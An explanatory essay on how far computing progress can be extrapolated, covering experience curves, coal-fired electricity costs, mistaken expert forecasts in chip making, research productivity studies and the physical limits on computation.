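Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Wright's law with Moore's law, meaning here any steady exponential fall in cost over time. They ran the same kind of hindcasts on 51 technologies. Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, even though they used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. When one law's forecast was too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

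The two laws agree because production in these industries has grown exponentially at a fairly steady rate. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, and each unit of that rise changes the logarithm of cost by ω, then the logarithm of cost drifts by a constant ωr a year. For transistors, r is 0.582 and ω is −0.849, which means that each doubling of cumulative production reduces the cost by about 44%. Their product is −0.494, almost exactly the drift of −0.498 that Lafond and colleagues measure directly. Yearly production fluctuates, but cumulative production is a sum over many years, which smooths out most of the fluctuations.

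A forecaster therefore learns little from the second law when both predict the same future. Their predictions would differ if production stopped following its trend, which it almost certainly would over a century. To keep cumulative production growing at the same rate (r = 0.582) for a hundred years, manufacturers would have to raise the cumulative number of transistors by a factor of about 10^25. If cumulative production grew by 10% a year instead, Wright's law would predict that transistors become about 3,000 times cheaper over the century, compared with 5 × 10^21 times if the old trend over time continued.

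Whether Wright's law deserves more trust in that situation depends on whether increased production causes costs to fall. It may, because producers gain experience, but lower costs also increase sales and therefore production. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation is well established but the causal relationship is not.

In both models, cost can keep falling forever, and a fall from two-trillionths of a cent to one-trillionth is no harder than a fall from two dollars to one. A lower limit on cost that lies outside the range of past data cannot affect the estimates.

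The data also leave out most technologies that disappointed. Lafond and colleagues took their series from published studies of experience curves, and they warn of a strong sample bias. An invention that never reached the market has no prices to collect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster looking at a young technology does not yet know whether it will improve.

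### Coal-fired electricity

A cost can fall for most of a century and then stop falling, as the cost of coal-fired electricity did in the United States. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) reconstructed its average cost from 1882 to 2006. They found that, adjusted for inflation, it fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 3 cents, and had risen by 57% to nearly 5 cents by 2006.

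A forecaster in 1970 had 68 years of data in which the cost fell by an average of about 3.3% a year. Extending that trend to 2006 gives about 0.9 cents, less than a fifth of the actual cost.

The cost of coal-fired electricity consists of fuel, the capital to build the power station, and operation and maintenance. Fuel cost is the delivered price of coal divided by the energy in the coal and by the station's efficiency, the share of that energy it turns into electricity. Efficiency rose from below 3% in the earliest stations to an average of about 33% by the 1960s, so a kilowatt-hour needed less than a tenth as much coal. McNerney and colleagues attribute 55% of the fall in cost up to 1970 to this improvement and another 26% to running the stations for more of the time, which spread the cost of building them over more electricity.

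Neither improvement could be repeated. A station can't run more than 100% of the time, and the average efficiency of American stations has hardly changed since the 1960s. The steam cycles in current designs have a theoretical limit of around 46%, before losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment. Raising the average from 33% to 43% would be a considerable engineering achievement but would cut fuel costs by only 23%.

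The price of coal has fluctuated for 130 years without any clear trend. McNerney and colleagues suggest that this is because coal is a traded commodity. If coal were clearly going to become much more expensive, speculators would buy it now and push up today's price. They cannot trade knowledge of how to build a better boiler in this way, so the cost of a technology can fall predictably for decades while the cost of its raw material does not.

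Most of the increase after 1970 came from construction costs, which doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required equipment to control pollution. So fuel did not by itself stop the total cost from falling. The floor is an inference about what would happen if construction costs started to fall again. Fuel made up a little under half of the total by 2006, so even if power stations cost nothing to build and maintain, the cost of electricity would fall by only a little more than half, compared with the tenfold reduction before 1970.

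A small cost that never falls is hard to see while larger ones are falling. Suppose that 1% of a product's cost is fixed and the other 99% halves every two years. After six years, the total is only about 7% above a pure exponential, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After about thirteen years, the fixed part is half of what remains. The product can never become more than 100 times cheaper, but its early prices would not have revealed this limit, so a forecaster would have had to examine the parts of the cost separately. In computing, electricity is an obvious part to examine, since a cheaper chip does not reduce the power bill unless it also uses less energy per operation.

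The pollution controls also made a coal station in 1990 a different product from one in 1960. McNerney and colleagues compare this with the Model T Ford, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. Extrapolation works best while buyers continue to want the same product.

### Predicted limits that chip makers passed

People who know an industry can account for floors and bottlenecks that a fitted line ignores, but their forecasts are not always more accurate. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, according to research that Farmer and Lafond cite. In chip making, experts were repeatedly too pessimistic, announcing limits that engineers later passed.

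The best-documented case is optical lithography, the process of printing circuits with light. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces forecasts of its end back to 1977. Experts at the time expected it to print features no smaller than about 1.4 micrometres (millionths of a metre), and expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it before the end of the 1980s.

Their calculation began with a correct formula from optics. The smallest feature a lens can print is kλ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) is a measure of the size of the lens, and k depends on the optics and the light-sensitive coating. The experts took k to be 1. A larger lens prints finer features but has a smaller depth of focus, the depth over which the image stays sharp, and a silicon wafer is never perfectly flat. The depth of focus is 0.5λ/NA², and chip makers wanted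 it to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature, which limits NA to about 0.167. Experts also thought that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be difficult to use. Dividing 240 by 0.167 gives a smallest feature of about 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 micrometres.

The formulas held, but their inputs changed. Lens makers produced much larger lenses than anyone had thought practical. Chip makers learned to work with a smaller depth of focus, so the factor of three no longer applied. Better coatings helped bring k down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 experts had revised the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years.

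This forecast was also wrong. The switch from 193-nanometre lasers to much shorter wavelengths came only around 2020, about thirty years later than experts in the late 1970s had expected. Companies that acted on the forecast spent heavily, and IBM alone had put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography by the time Henderson wrote.

Henderson argues that the experts had worked with one design for so long that they wrongly assumed the performance of its parts could not change. She also finds that the history of lithography fits an S-curve quite well in retrospect, but that forecasters who used the curve to predict lithography's end were repeatedly wrong. Anyone trying to locate the top of an S-curve in advance, for one technology or many, faces the same problem.

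Forecasts a few years ahead, by people working on the next product, have done better. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, a panellist expected fin-shaped transistors to work well down to the 10-nanometre generation and to be usable with difficulty at 7 nanometres. He thought a design with the gate wrapped around the channel might take over at 5. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, kept the fins until its "3 nm" generation and changed to the wrapped design at "2 nm". The panellist was right about the order of events but expected the change slightly too early.

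### Announcements that Moore's law was over

Moore's law held for decades beyond the ten years Moore originally forecast, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls its record a fifty-year winning streak.

People were predicting the end of Moore's law for much of that time. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Intel engineer Mark Bohr as saying, "The end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away," and finds that the phrase "end of Moore's law" has been in regular use since the late 1990s.

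One common argument was that the rising price of factories would end Moore's Law. The industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson and his father answered it in *Scientific American* in 1996, when Intel was spending $1.1 billion on a factory in Oregon and $1.3 billion on another in Arizona. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, written 21 years later, G. Dan Hutcheson noted that factories had become ten times as expensive without stopping the trend. By his own count, his record against predictions that it would end was 38 to 0.

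Hutcheson tallied the score himself, and it would be weak evidence even if every case were sound. If a trend lasts fifty years and someone announces its end every year, forty-nine of the announcements are wrong and the last one is right. A long run of false alarms therefore shows that the people raising them cannot predict when the trend will end, but not that the end is far away. Hutcheson's count also predates Jones's finding that transistor density has risen much more slowly since 2020.

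By 2022 even industry leaders disagreed about Moore's law. SemiAnalysis' *A Century of Moore's Law* (2022) contrasts predictions by several of them, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel. Some of this disagreement may be over what the term means, since the number of transistors on a chip can keep rising after the cost of each one has stopped falling.

Companies also helped Moore's law hold for so long by turning its predictions into production goals (Mollick, 2006). Forecasters cannot expect the same help with a technology that has no such industry behind it.

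### Forecasts that came too early

The chip industry overestimated processor speeds in the same years that others underestimated how far transistors would shrink. In its official roadmap, a consensus document that it revised often, the industry at first predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation. Manufacturers achieved 3 to 4 gigahertz, according to Markov. Transistors shrank on schedule, but the end of Dennard scaling kept clock speeds from rising. Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling.

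The forecasters did not foresee that one trend would break while a closely related one continued. Size and speed had improved together for decades, so past data gave no indication of which would stop first. Someone who had studied leakage currents might have guessed correctly, but the consensus forecast of the industry's own specialists was wrong.

Quantum computers had no comparable history to extrapolate. They store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and could solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. The Quantum Information Science and Technology Experts Panel's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004) set out goals for the field for a US government research agency. According to Markov, it forecast 50 physical qubits by 2012. IBM announced a prototype of that size in late 2017, about five years after the forecast date.

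Even a perfect forecast of the number of qubits would have given a poor idea of when quantum computers would become useful, because qubits make frequent errors and a large calculation needs many physical qubits to act together as one reliable qubit. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) judged that a large machine with full error correction still appeared far off, and that average error rates in the larger devices would first have to fall by a factor of 10 to 100. Four years later, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *5 Year Update to the Next Steps in Quantum Computing* (2024), machines were still noisy and could perform only a limited number of operations.

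Markov says the 10-gigahertz and 50-qubit forecasts went wrong because forecasters counted on technical solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them, and overlooked important limits. The experts who expected lithography to end made the opposite error, assuming that no solutions would come. But lithography engineers already had a working process and could improve its lenses, coatings and methods one at a time, while higher clock speeds required a way around the heat, and none existed. This difference may explain the opposite errors, but a handful of cases remembered for being striking cannot establish a rule.

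Kurzweil's forecasts for nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream, depend even more on inventions that nobody has made. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected that in the 2020s nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries and interact with neurons. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects that nanobots will link the brain to computers outside the body in the 2030s. Over those nineteen years, the expected date moved about a decade later. The remaining wait did get shorter, but a decade is a large delay for a forecast that originally looked about twenty years ahead.

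Kurzweil has been much more accurate about computing, where he could extend a measured curve, although that curve has risen more slowly than his theory of accelerating returns requires. He had no such curve for nanobots. Chips became smaller and cheaper throughout the period, but those trends do not show when somebody will work out how to build, power and steer a robot inside a capillary. Even Farmer and Lafond's shortest forecasts need six years of prices, and nobody has yet sold a nanobot of the kind Kurzweil describes.

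## The research effort behind the trend

A chart of transistor counts shows what research achieved, but not how much research it took. Suppose that each doubling takes 14% more researchers than the one before. After 22 doublings, the industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as at the start. The chart shows a straight line as long as companies keep hiring enough researchers, and the line bends only when hiring falls behind.

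In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

### Counting researchers

The four economists treat a growth rate as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If doubling the number of transistors every two years once took 1,000 researchers and now takes 18,000, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

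To estimate the number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers. A company that spends $1 billion when such workers earn $100,000 counts as having 10,000 "effective researchers", even if it spent part of the money on equipment. Dividing by wages removes spending growth that only reflects higher pay.

For chips, the study compared the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms with growth in density of 35% a year, a logarithmic rate equal to doubling every two years. That rate stayed about the same from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years. Even Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes the study's general conclusion, calls Moore's law perhaps the strongest evidence for it.

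The study found the same pattern elsewhere. Crop yields kept rising, but research aimed at raising them grew much faster. In samples of individual firms, research spending also outpaced growth. For medicine, the economists measured output as the years of life saved by lower death rates. Their estimates show research productivity falling by factors of 1.2 to 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers, according to *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

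### If effort stops growing

Economists describe rising difficulty with the equation

(dA/dt)/A = αSA^(−β).

The left side is the growth rate of the technology level A, which for chips is the number of transistors. S is the number of effective researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves. Each time A doubles, the same percentage gain takes 2^β times as many researchers.

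If β is zero, progress never gets harder, and the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. The economist Paul Romer built an influential growth model on this assumption in 1990. If it had held for chips, the 18-fold increase in researchers would have made the number of transistors double every six weeks by 2014.

With β above zero, growth stays constant only if S rises in proportion to A^β. We can therefore estimate β by dividing the growth rate of effort by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, β is 6.7% divided by 35%, or about 0.19. For the US economy, with growth of about 2% a year and effort doubling every 13 years, β is about 2.7.

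Each doubling therefore makes further progress about 14% harder in chips, but more than six times harder in the economy as a whole. By this measure, chips are unusually easy to keep improving. Research productivity in chips fell quickly only because the industry went through about 22 doublings in 43 years.

Now suppose that effort stops growing. If the growth rate at that moment is g, the equation gives a growth rate after t years of g/(1 + βgt) and a total improvement of (1 + βgt)^(1/β). Starting from a doubling time of two years, with β at 0.19, the results are:

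| Years after effort stops growing | Doubling time | Total improvement | Improvement if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | about 15 times | about 33 times |
| 50 | 8.6 years | about 2,000 times | about 40 million times |
| 100 | 15 years | about 40,000 times | about 10^15 times |

A fixed number of researchers would still improve chips enormously over a century, but they would achieve about 15 doublings instead of 50. The equation also includes no maximum, so it is too optimistic for a technology approaching a hard limit.

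### The cost of a new process

The research figures leave out the cost of building chip factories. Intel's Arizona factory of 1996 cost $1.3 billion. A state-of-the-art one now costs more than $10 billion, according to an essay for the OECD by H. Kressel of the investment firm Warburg Pincus. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (16 July 2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced a further $100 billion for Arizona. That is probably enough for four or more factories, including some that package finished chips, at an average of up to $25 billion each.

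A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors. If it costs twice as much as the last one but produces three times as many transistors, the building cost per transistor falls by a third. The industry coped with rising factory costs this way for decades. But Kressel reports that the cost of a transistor has begun to rise in the most advanced processes, so these processes pay off only for products that sell in very large numbers or need the highest performance.

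Few companies can afford such factories. Kressel lists six that make the most advanced chips in volume: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron, SK Hynix and Western Digital. The last three specialise in memory. The industry site SemiWiki names Intel, Samsung and perhaps the Japanese newcomer Rapidus as possible alternatives to TSMC for 2-nanometre logic chips. The equipment business is even more concentrated. Richard Jones notes in *Moore's Law, past and future* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which cost over $100 million each.

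Concentration helps to pay for progress because one company can spread its fixed costs over sales that several used to share. If four equal companies become one, the survivor has four times the sales to support a new process. After that, only a larger market can pay for further increases in spending.

For now, the market is growing fast enough. TSMC expected its revenue to rise by slightly more than 40% in 2026, mainly because of demand for AI chips, and raised its capital budget for the year to $60–64 billion. Advanced processes account for 70–80% of the budget.

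More money cannot produce a new process quickly. Wei said that developing one, building the capacity for it and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. Work on successive processes overlaps, so new ones arrive more often than that. TSMC plans volume production of its next full generation, A14, in 2028 and of two variants in 2029. But a company that decides to spend more in 2026 may not see the results until the early 2030s.

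The expected gain in density is small by historical standards. A14 will fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area than the 2-nanometre generation. At 20% per generation, doubling takes almost four generations, or roughly eight to eleven years if a new one arrives every two or three years. Kressel cites industry sources that also expect density to double over a decade. If they are right, density now grows at about a fifth of its old rate. Research productivity, measured by density, would then have fallen about fivefold since 2014 even if the number of researchers had not grown.

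### Objections to the 18-fold figure

The study's result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues point out that an idea might instead add a fixed number of transistors. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was over a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971, so by that definition research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

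Both definitions fit the same history, and the objection is a good one to the claim that ideas in the everyday sense are running out. It matters less for forecasting, because extending Moore's law requires continued exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

The 18-fold rise in effort may also be too high. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could cancel it:

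- Leaving out research on things other than semiconductors reduces the rise to eightfold. Bloom and his co-authors make this adjustment themselves in an alternative estimate.
- Semiconductors now have many other uses, such as solar cells and sensors. If half of the remaining research concerns these, the rise is fourfold.
- If the most talented people have moved to software, the average chip researcher may produce only a quarter as many ideas, which cancels the rest of the rise.
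- If ageing companies have become half as good at turning ideas into products, the ideas themselves have become twice as easy to find.

Only the first adjustment uses data on the firms' research. The others are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. Their adjustments do show that the estimate is fragile, which was their aim. A plausible range for the rise is perhaps fourfold to 18-fold.

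The adjustments for talent and bureaucracy matter less for the century-long forecast. If a doubling takes more people because they are less able or their employers are slower, the industry still has to pay them. The cause does matter if it can be reversed. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, notes that Intel's spending has a very large effect on the estimates and suggests that some companies may have got worse at research. If so, a better-run competitor could recover part of the lost productivity, which would not be possible if productivity fell because engineers had already made the easy improvements.

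Companies may also have spent more on research because they were selling more chips. Those sales certainly provided the money. The study's conclusion would be weaker if much of the extra research was unnecessary, for example because rival firms were solving the same problems separately.

Suppose such duplication makes useful research grow only as the square root of the number of researchers. An 18-fold rise in researchers then produces only 4.2 times as much useful research, and β falls to about 0.1. If hiring stopped, growth would take 30 years to halve instead of 15. But companies that kept duplicating each other's work would still need 18 times as many researchers to sustain another 43 years of steady growth.

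### New fields in place of old ones

A single technology may get harder to improve even if technology in general does not. Guzey and colleagues note that someone studying this question two centuries ago would have had to measure progress in mechanical gears, which would have revealed nothing about transistors. Bloom accepts the point in an interview they quote, calling it fairly obvious that individual areas slow down and asking whether enough new fields appear to compensate.

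The study answers with the 41-fold fall in research productivity across the whole US economy, which should include any gains from new fields. For this figure, output is measured by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues consider this a terrible measure of innovation. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

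Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, avoid this problem by using patents as the measure of ideas. They linked patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. Breakthrough patents per dollar rose too, so trivial patents don't account for all of the increase.

Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research tended to obtain about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was 4.8%. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken, so they attribute disappointing economic growth to other causes. One possibility they raise is that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas.

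Fort and colleagues' results are good evidence that ideas in general are not running out, although many important ideas never become patents. The results are much weaker evidence about Moore's law, because a chip company can obtain more patents per dollar while the next doubling of density becomes more expensive. Fort and colleagues also criticise the earlier study for assuming that ideas translate one-to-one into economic growth, but this criticism hardly applies to chips, where the study counted transistors directly.

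Kressel expects better packaging, three-dimensional structures and faster connections between chips to keep computers improving after transistors stop shrinking. This is plausible, but the industry has already made some changes of this kind. Between 1971 and 2014 it adopted fin-shaped transistors and several generations of lithography, and research effort still rose 18-fold. To keep progress from getting harder, future changes would have to make research easier than those did.

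### Researchers and money for another century

If research effort had to keep rising 18-fold every 43 years, it would rise about 830-fold in a century. The next table compares this with the lower estimates. It assumes that the old doubling time of two years continues, that researchers' wages grow by 2% a year and the world economy by 3%, and that chip research starts at 0.1% of world output.

| Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Rise needed over a century | Final share of world output | Improvement over a century if effort stays constant |
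|---|---|---|---|
| 18-fold | about 830-fold | 31% | about 40,000 times |
| 8-fold | about 130-fold | 5% | about 350,000 times |
| 4-fold | about 25-fold | 1% | about 6 million times |

The world could easily afford the research on the lowest estimate, but on the highest, chip research would take nearly a third of world output, which no plausible demand for computers would justify. In every row, research spending has to grow much faster than the economy, because both wages and the number of researchers rise. If research effort stays constant, the improvement is at least eight orders of magnitude smaller than the 10^15-fold gain that a doubling every two years would produce.

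Slower growth in effort gives a result in between. With the 18-fold estimate and effort growing by 2% a year, chips improve by a factor of about ten million in a century, and their doubling time eventually settles at about seven years.

Chip makers would also have to pay for factories. The cost of a factory rose about 19-fold in thirty years, from Intel's $1.3 billion to TSMC's $25 billion, or very roughly tenfold after inflation. At that pace, a single factory would cost about $50 trillion in today's money a century from now. Long before then, chip makers would have to find a cheaper way to make chips or accept slower progress.

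A forecaster who extends Moore's law for a century must therefore expect either that research budgets will outgrow the economy throughout or that research will become much cheaper. A new computing technology with plenty of easy improvements left could make it cheaper, as could AI systems that do the researchers' work.

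## What the laws of physics permit a computer to do

A new computing technology can make progress cheap again only if the laws of physics leave room for improvement. Physicists can estimate how much room there is without knowing what the technology will be, because every computer has to store bits in physical objects, change those bits and send signals between the objects.

### Landauer's limit on erasure

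Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat. The basic laws of physics are one-to-one, which means that two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the difference between those two cases has to survive somewhere else. If it passes into another bit, as Lloyd explains, the computer has only moved the information. If it passes into the random motion of molecules, it raises their entropy (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements they might be in) by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, that much entropy carries heat of at least

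kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A computer that gives off one kilowatt of heat can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second, whatever its circuit design.

Ordinary computers constantly erase bits, even when running programs that don't explicitly delete anything. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the answer, losing the information that would distinguish this sum from 1 plus 3. But the limit applies only when information is lost. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated, incorrectly, that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat. A NOT operation, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information because the input can always be worked out from the output.

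Refrigerating a chip in a room-temperature environment doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy the chip itself must dissipate per erased bit, is proportional to temperature, so at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, it is 71 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator releases 71 joules into the room for every joule it removes from the chip, which exactly cancels the saving. Cooling lowers the total only if the surroundings are cold too, as they are in deep space.

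Experimenters confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012, according to Markov. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) measured how little energy it takes to move a bit. Their bit is a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconducting film, that can sit in either of two neighbouring spots. They pushed it back and forth with an alternating current at 4.2 kelvin and tracked its magnetic field with a sensor on the tip of a probe. They calculated the work done in each cycle from the lag between the push and the movement.

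The lowest energy measured for moving a bit back and forth was about 1.6 × 10^-22 joules, or four times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at that temperature. An earlier experiment, which pushed a single vortex out of a superconductor, had found about 4 × 10^-19 joules. Moving a bit does not erase it, so the new measurement does not test the limit. Fridman and colleagues only simulated erasure, and found that it would take less than ten times the limit.

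### Energy and the speed of an operation

A computer that erased nothing would still need energy to work quickly. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move to a state that a measurement can distinguish with certainty from the original. In quantum mechanics, a system is a combination of components with different energies, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy. If the system has little energy, its components oscillate slowly, so it takes a long time to reach a state fully distinguishable from its original one.

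Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, turned this into a strict bound. If E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have, each such change takes a time of at least

t = h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. Let S(t) measure the overlap between the system's state at the start and at time t, so that S is 1 at first and 0 when the two are fully distinguishable. The real part of S is an average of cosines, one for each energy. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term gives

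Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S reaches zero, so do its real and imaginary parts, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. So t must be at least h/(4E).

One joule of energy allows a computer to perform at most 6 × 10^33 operations a second. The parts that do the computing must contain this energy, but in principle they can reuse it indefinitely. Dividing the energy among more parts does not raise this limit, because with twice as many logic gates, each gate has half the energy and works at half the speed.

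An older bound, by Mandelstam and Tamm, depends on how widely the system's energy is spread around its average. It doesn't by itself limit the speed of a computer with a given average energy, because the spread can be arbitrarily large while the average stays fixed. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) showed that the two bounds together are tight, so nobody can derive a stricter one from the average and the spread alone.

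Bremermann's limit, from 1962, also predates Margolus and Levitin's bound. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) describes it as a maximum rate of computation for an isolated physical system. The mathematician Hans Bremermann combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle to get c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Margolus and Levitin's bound allows four times as many operations for the same mass.

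The two numbers are close, but Bremermann's has a weaker basis. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, which does not require a precise energy measurement to take a long time. Margolus and Levitin add that the earlier bounds based on average energy concern how fast a system can communicate bits rather than how fast it can change state.

### Memory and the Bekenstein bound

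To store n bits, an object needs 2^n distinguishable states. Confining a wave to a small space raises its energy, so a limited amount of energy in a limited space allows only a finite number of states. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a general ceiling in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E can hold no more than

2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light.

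The Bekenstein bound limits the information that one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can hold to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Bekenstein derived the bound by considering an object falling into a black hole. If the object could hold more entropy than the bound permits, total entropy could decrease, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The derivation therefore assumes that this law still holds when black holes are involved. The bound also counts all of the object's energy, including the energy in its mass.

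Bekenstein's bound, which only a black hole reaches, is far above what matter of this density seems able to store. Lloyd estimates from the particles that could occupy the space that the same kilogram and litre could hold at most about 2 × 10^31 bits, eleven orders of magnitude below the bound.

### Signal delay and parallel computing

No signal travels faster than light, so a large computer cannot act as a single fast one. Adding processors helps only as long as they can exchange results in time. Fisher published a bound on this in 1988, which Markov considers one of the few fundamental limits that come reasonably close to practice.

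In t steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions, the number of processors within that distance grows as t³, and each can do at most t steps, so together they can do at most about t⁴ steps that affect the answer. On a flat chip, the limit is about t³. A task that requires T steps on a single processor therefore requires at least about the fourth root of T steps on a three-dimensional parallel machine, or the cube root of T on a flat chip.

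Ignoring constant factors, a calculation that takes 10^12 steps on one processor needs at least 10,000 steps on a flat machine and at least 1,000 on a three-dimensional one, even with unlimited processors. Stacking circuits therefore makes this calculation at most ten times faster, and only if the number of layers can grow without limit. Markov calls the benefit significant but not dramatic.

The argument assumes that processors have a minimum size and that space has three dimensions, and both assumptions look hard to avoid. It applies only to a single calculation whose parts depend on each other, so a thousand computers can still solve a thousand unrelated problems in the time one computer takes to solve one.

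### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

In 2000 Lloyd combined these limits to calculate what the best possible one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules. If all that energy were used for logic, Margolus and Levitin's bound would allow 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

This "ultimate laptop" could use all of its energy only if its matter turned into radiation. Lloyd treats that radiation as light filling the litre, calculates its temperature as about 590 million kelvin, and uses its entropy to calculate a memory of 2 × 10^31 bits. Each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second. A bit would flip roughly ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine, so nearly all of the computation would have to happen in parallel.

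Lloyd compares this machine with others of the same mass:

| One-kilogram computer | Bits of memory | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop in 2000 | about 10^10 | about 10^10 |
| One bit on each atomic nucleus | about 10^25 | about 10^40 |
| Ultimate laptop | about 2 × 10^31 | about 5 × 10^50 |
| Black hole | about 4 × 10^16 | about 5 × 10^50 |

The black hole would be about 10^-27 metres in radius. It would have the same energy, and so the same speed, but far less memory because it would be so small. Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after about 10^32 operations, and stresses that physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity to know whether it could compute anything.

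Lloyd does not explain how to build any of the extreme machines. The calculation assumes that an operator can completely control a litre of plasma resembling a thermonuclear explosion, set its exact starting state and isolate it from everything else. These assumptions don't invalidate the upper bound, because relaxing any of them can only make the computer worse. But they do mean that the bound is not evidence that a computer can come close to it.

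Errors alone would probably prevent the ultimate laptop from running at full speed. Correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong, which releases heat. The laptop could radiate that heat fast enough only if fewer than about one operation in ten billion failed. Even then, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun emits.

The version that stores one bit on each nucleus is less extreme because it leaves ordinary matter intact, but its memory would be very hard to use. Lloyd calculates that reading and writing just 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits a second, would take thousands of years.

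### How many centuries the bounds allow

Lloyd estimates that Moore's law would take 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop, but considers it highly unlikely that the trend will last that long. The gap when he wrote was about forty orders of magnitude, or 133 doublings at nearly two years each. Markov's figure of 150 years for the same bound would require a doubling every thirteen or fourteen months.

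Four years later, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman looked for a limit on all future computing by any civilisation. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for their signals to reach us. They imagine a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads outward at nearly the speed of light, converts all the matter it meets into radiation and beams the energy home. Much of that energy never arrives or is weakened on the way, and the total received is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

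They then divide that energy by the minimum needed to process one bit, again kT ln 2. They set T to about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, the temperature below which an accelerating universe never falls. The result is 1.35 × 10^120 bits, so they conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years.

They do not show how they get from one number to the other, but they appear to start from a single bit. Reaching 10^120 bits then takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at eighteen months each. A computer that performs 10^10 operations a second already processes more than 10^17 bits a year, and starting from that figure shortens the estimate to about 500 years.

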